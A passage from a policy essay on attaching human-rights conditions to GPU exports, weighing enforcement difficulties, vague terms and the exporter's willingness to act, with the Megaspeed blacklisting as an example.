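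It also gives the exporter more to judge. A state could lose access to GPUs over a face search run on a ten-year-old server, and it would object that its imported chips had only analysed hospital scans. Some governments would refuse the terms and buy elsewhere. Broad wording such as "respect for human rights" would invite selective enforcement, since nearly every country breaches it in some way. A short list of specific prohibited practices is fairer to the buyer and easier to check. Targeted abuse could still go undetected, for example if police used face recognition to find a critic and then attributed the arrest to an informant.

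The exporting government must also be willing to act. BIS took more than two years to restrict Megaspeed after opening an investigation into the company. President Trump said the Commerce Secretary had been careful not to upset China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Megaspeed was a private company suspected of helping a rival. Suspending chip sales to a friendly government over how its police behave would be a harder decision, even with good evidence.
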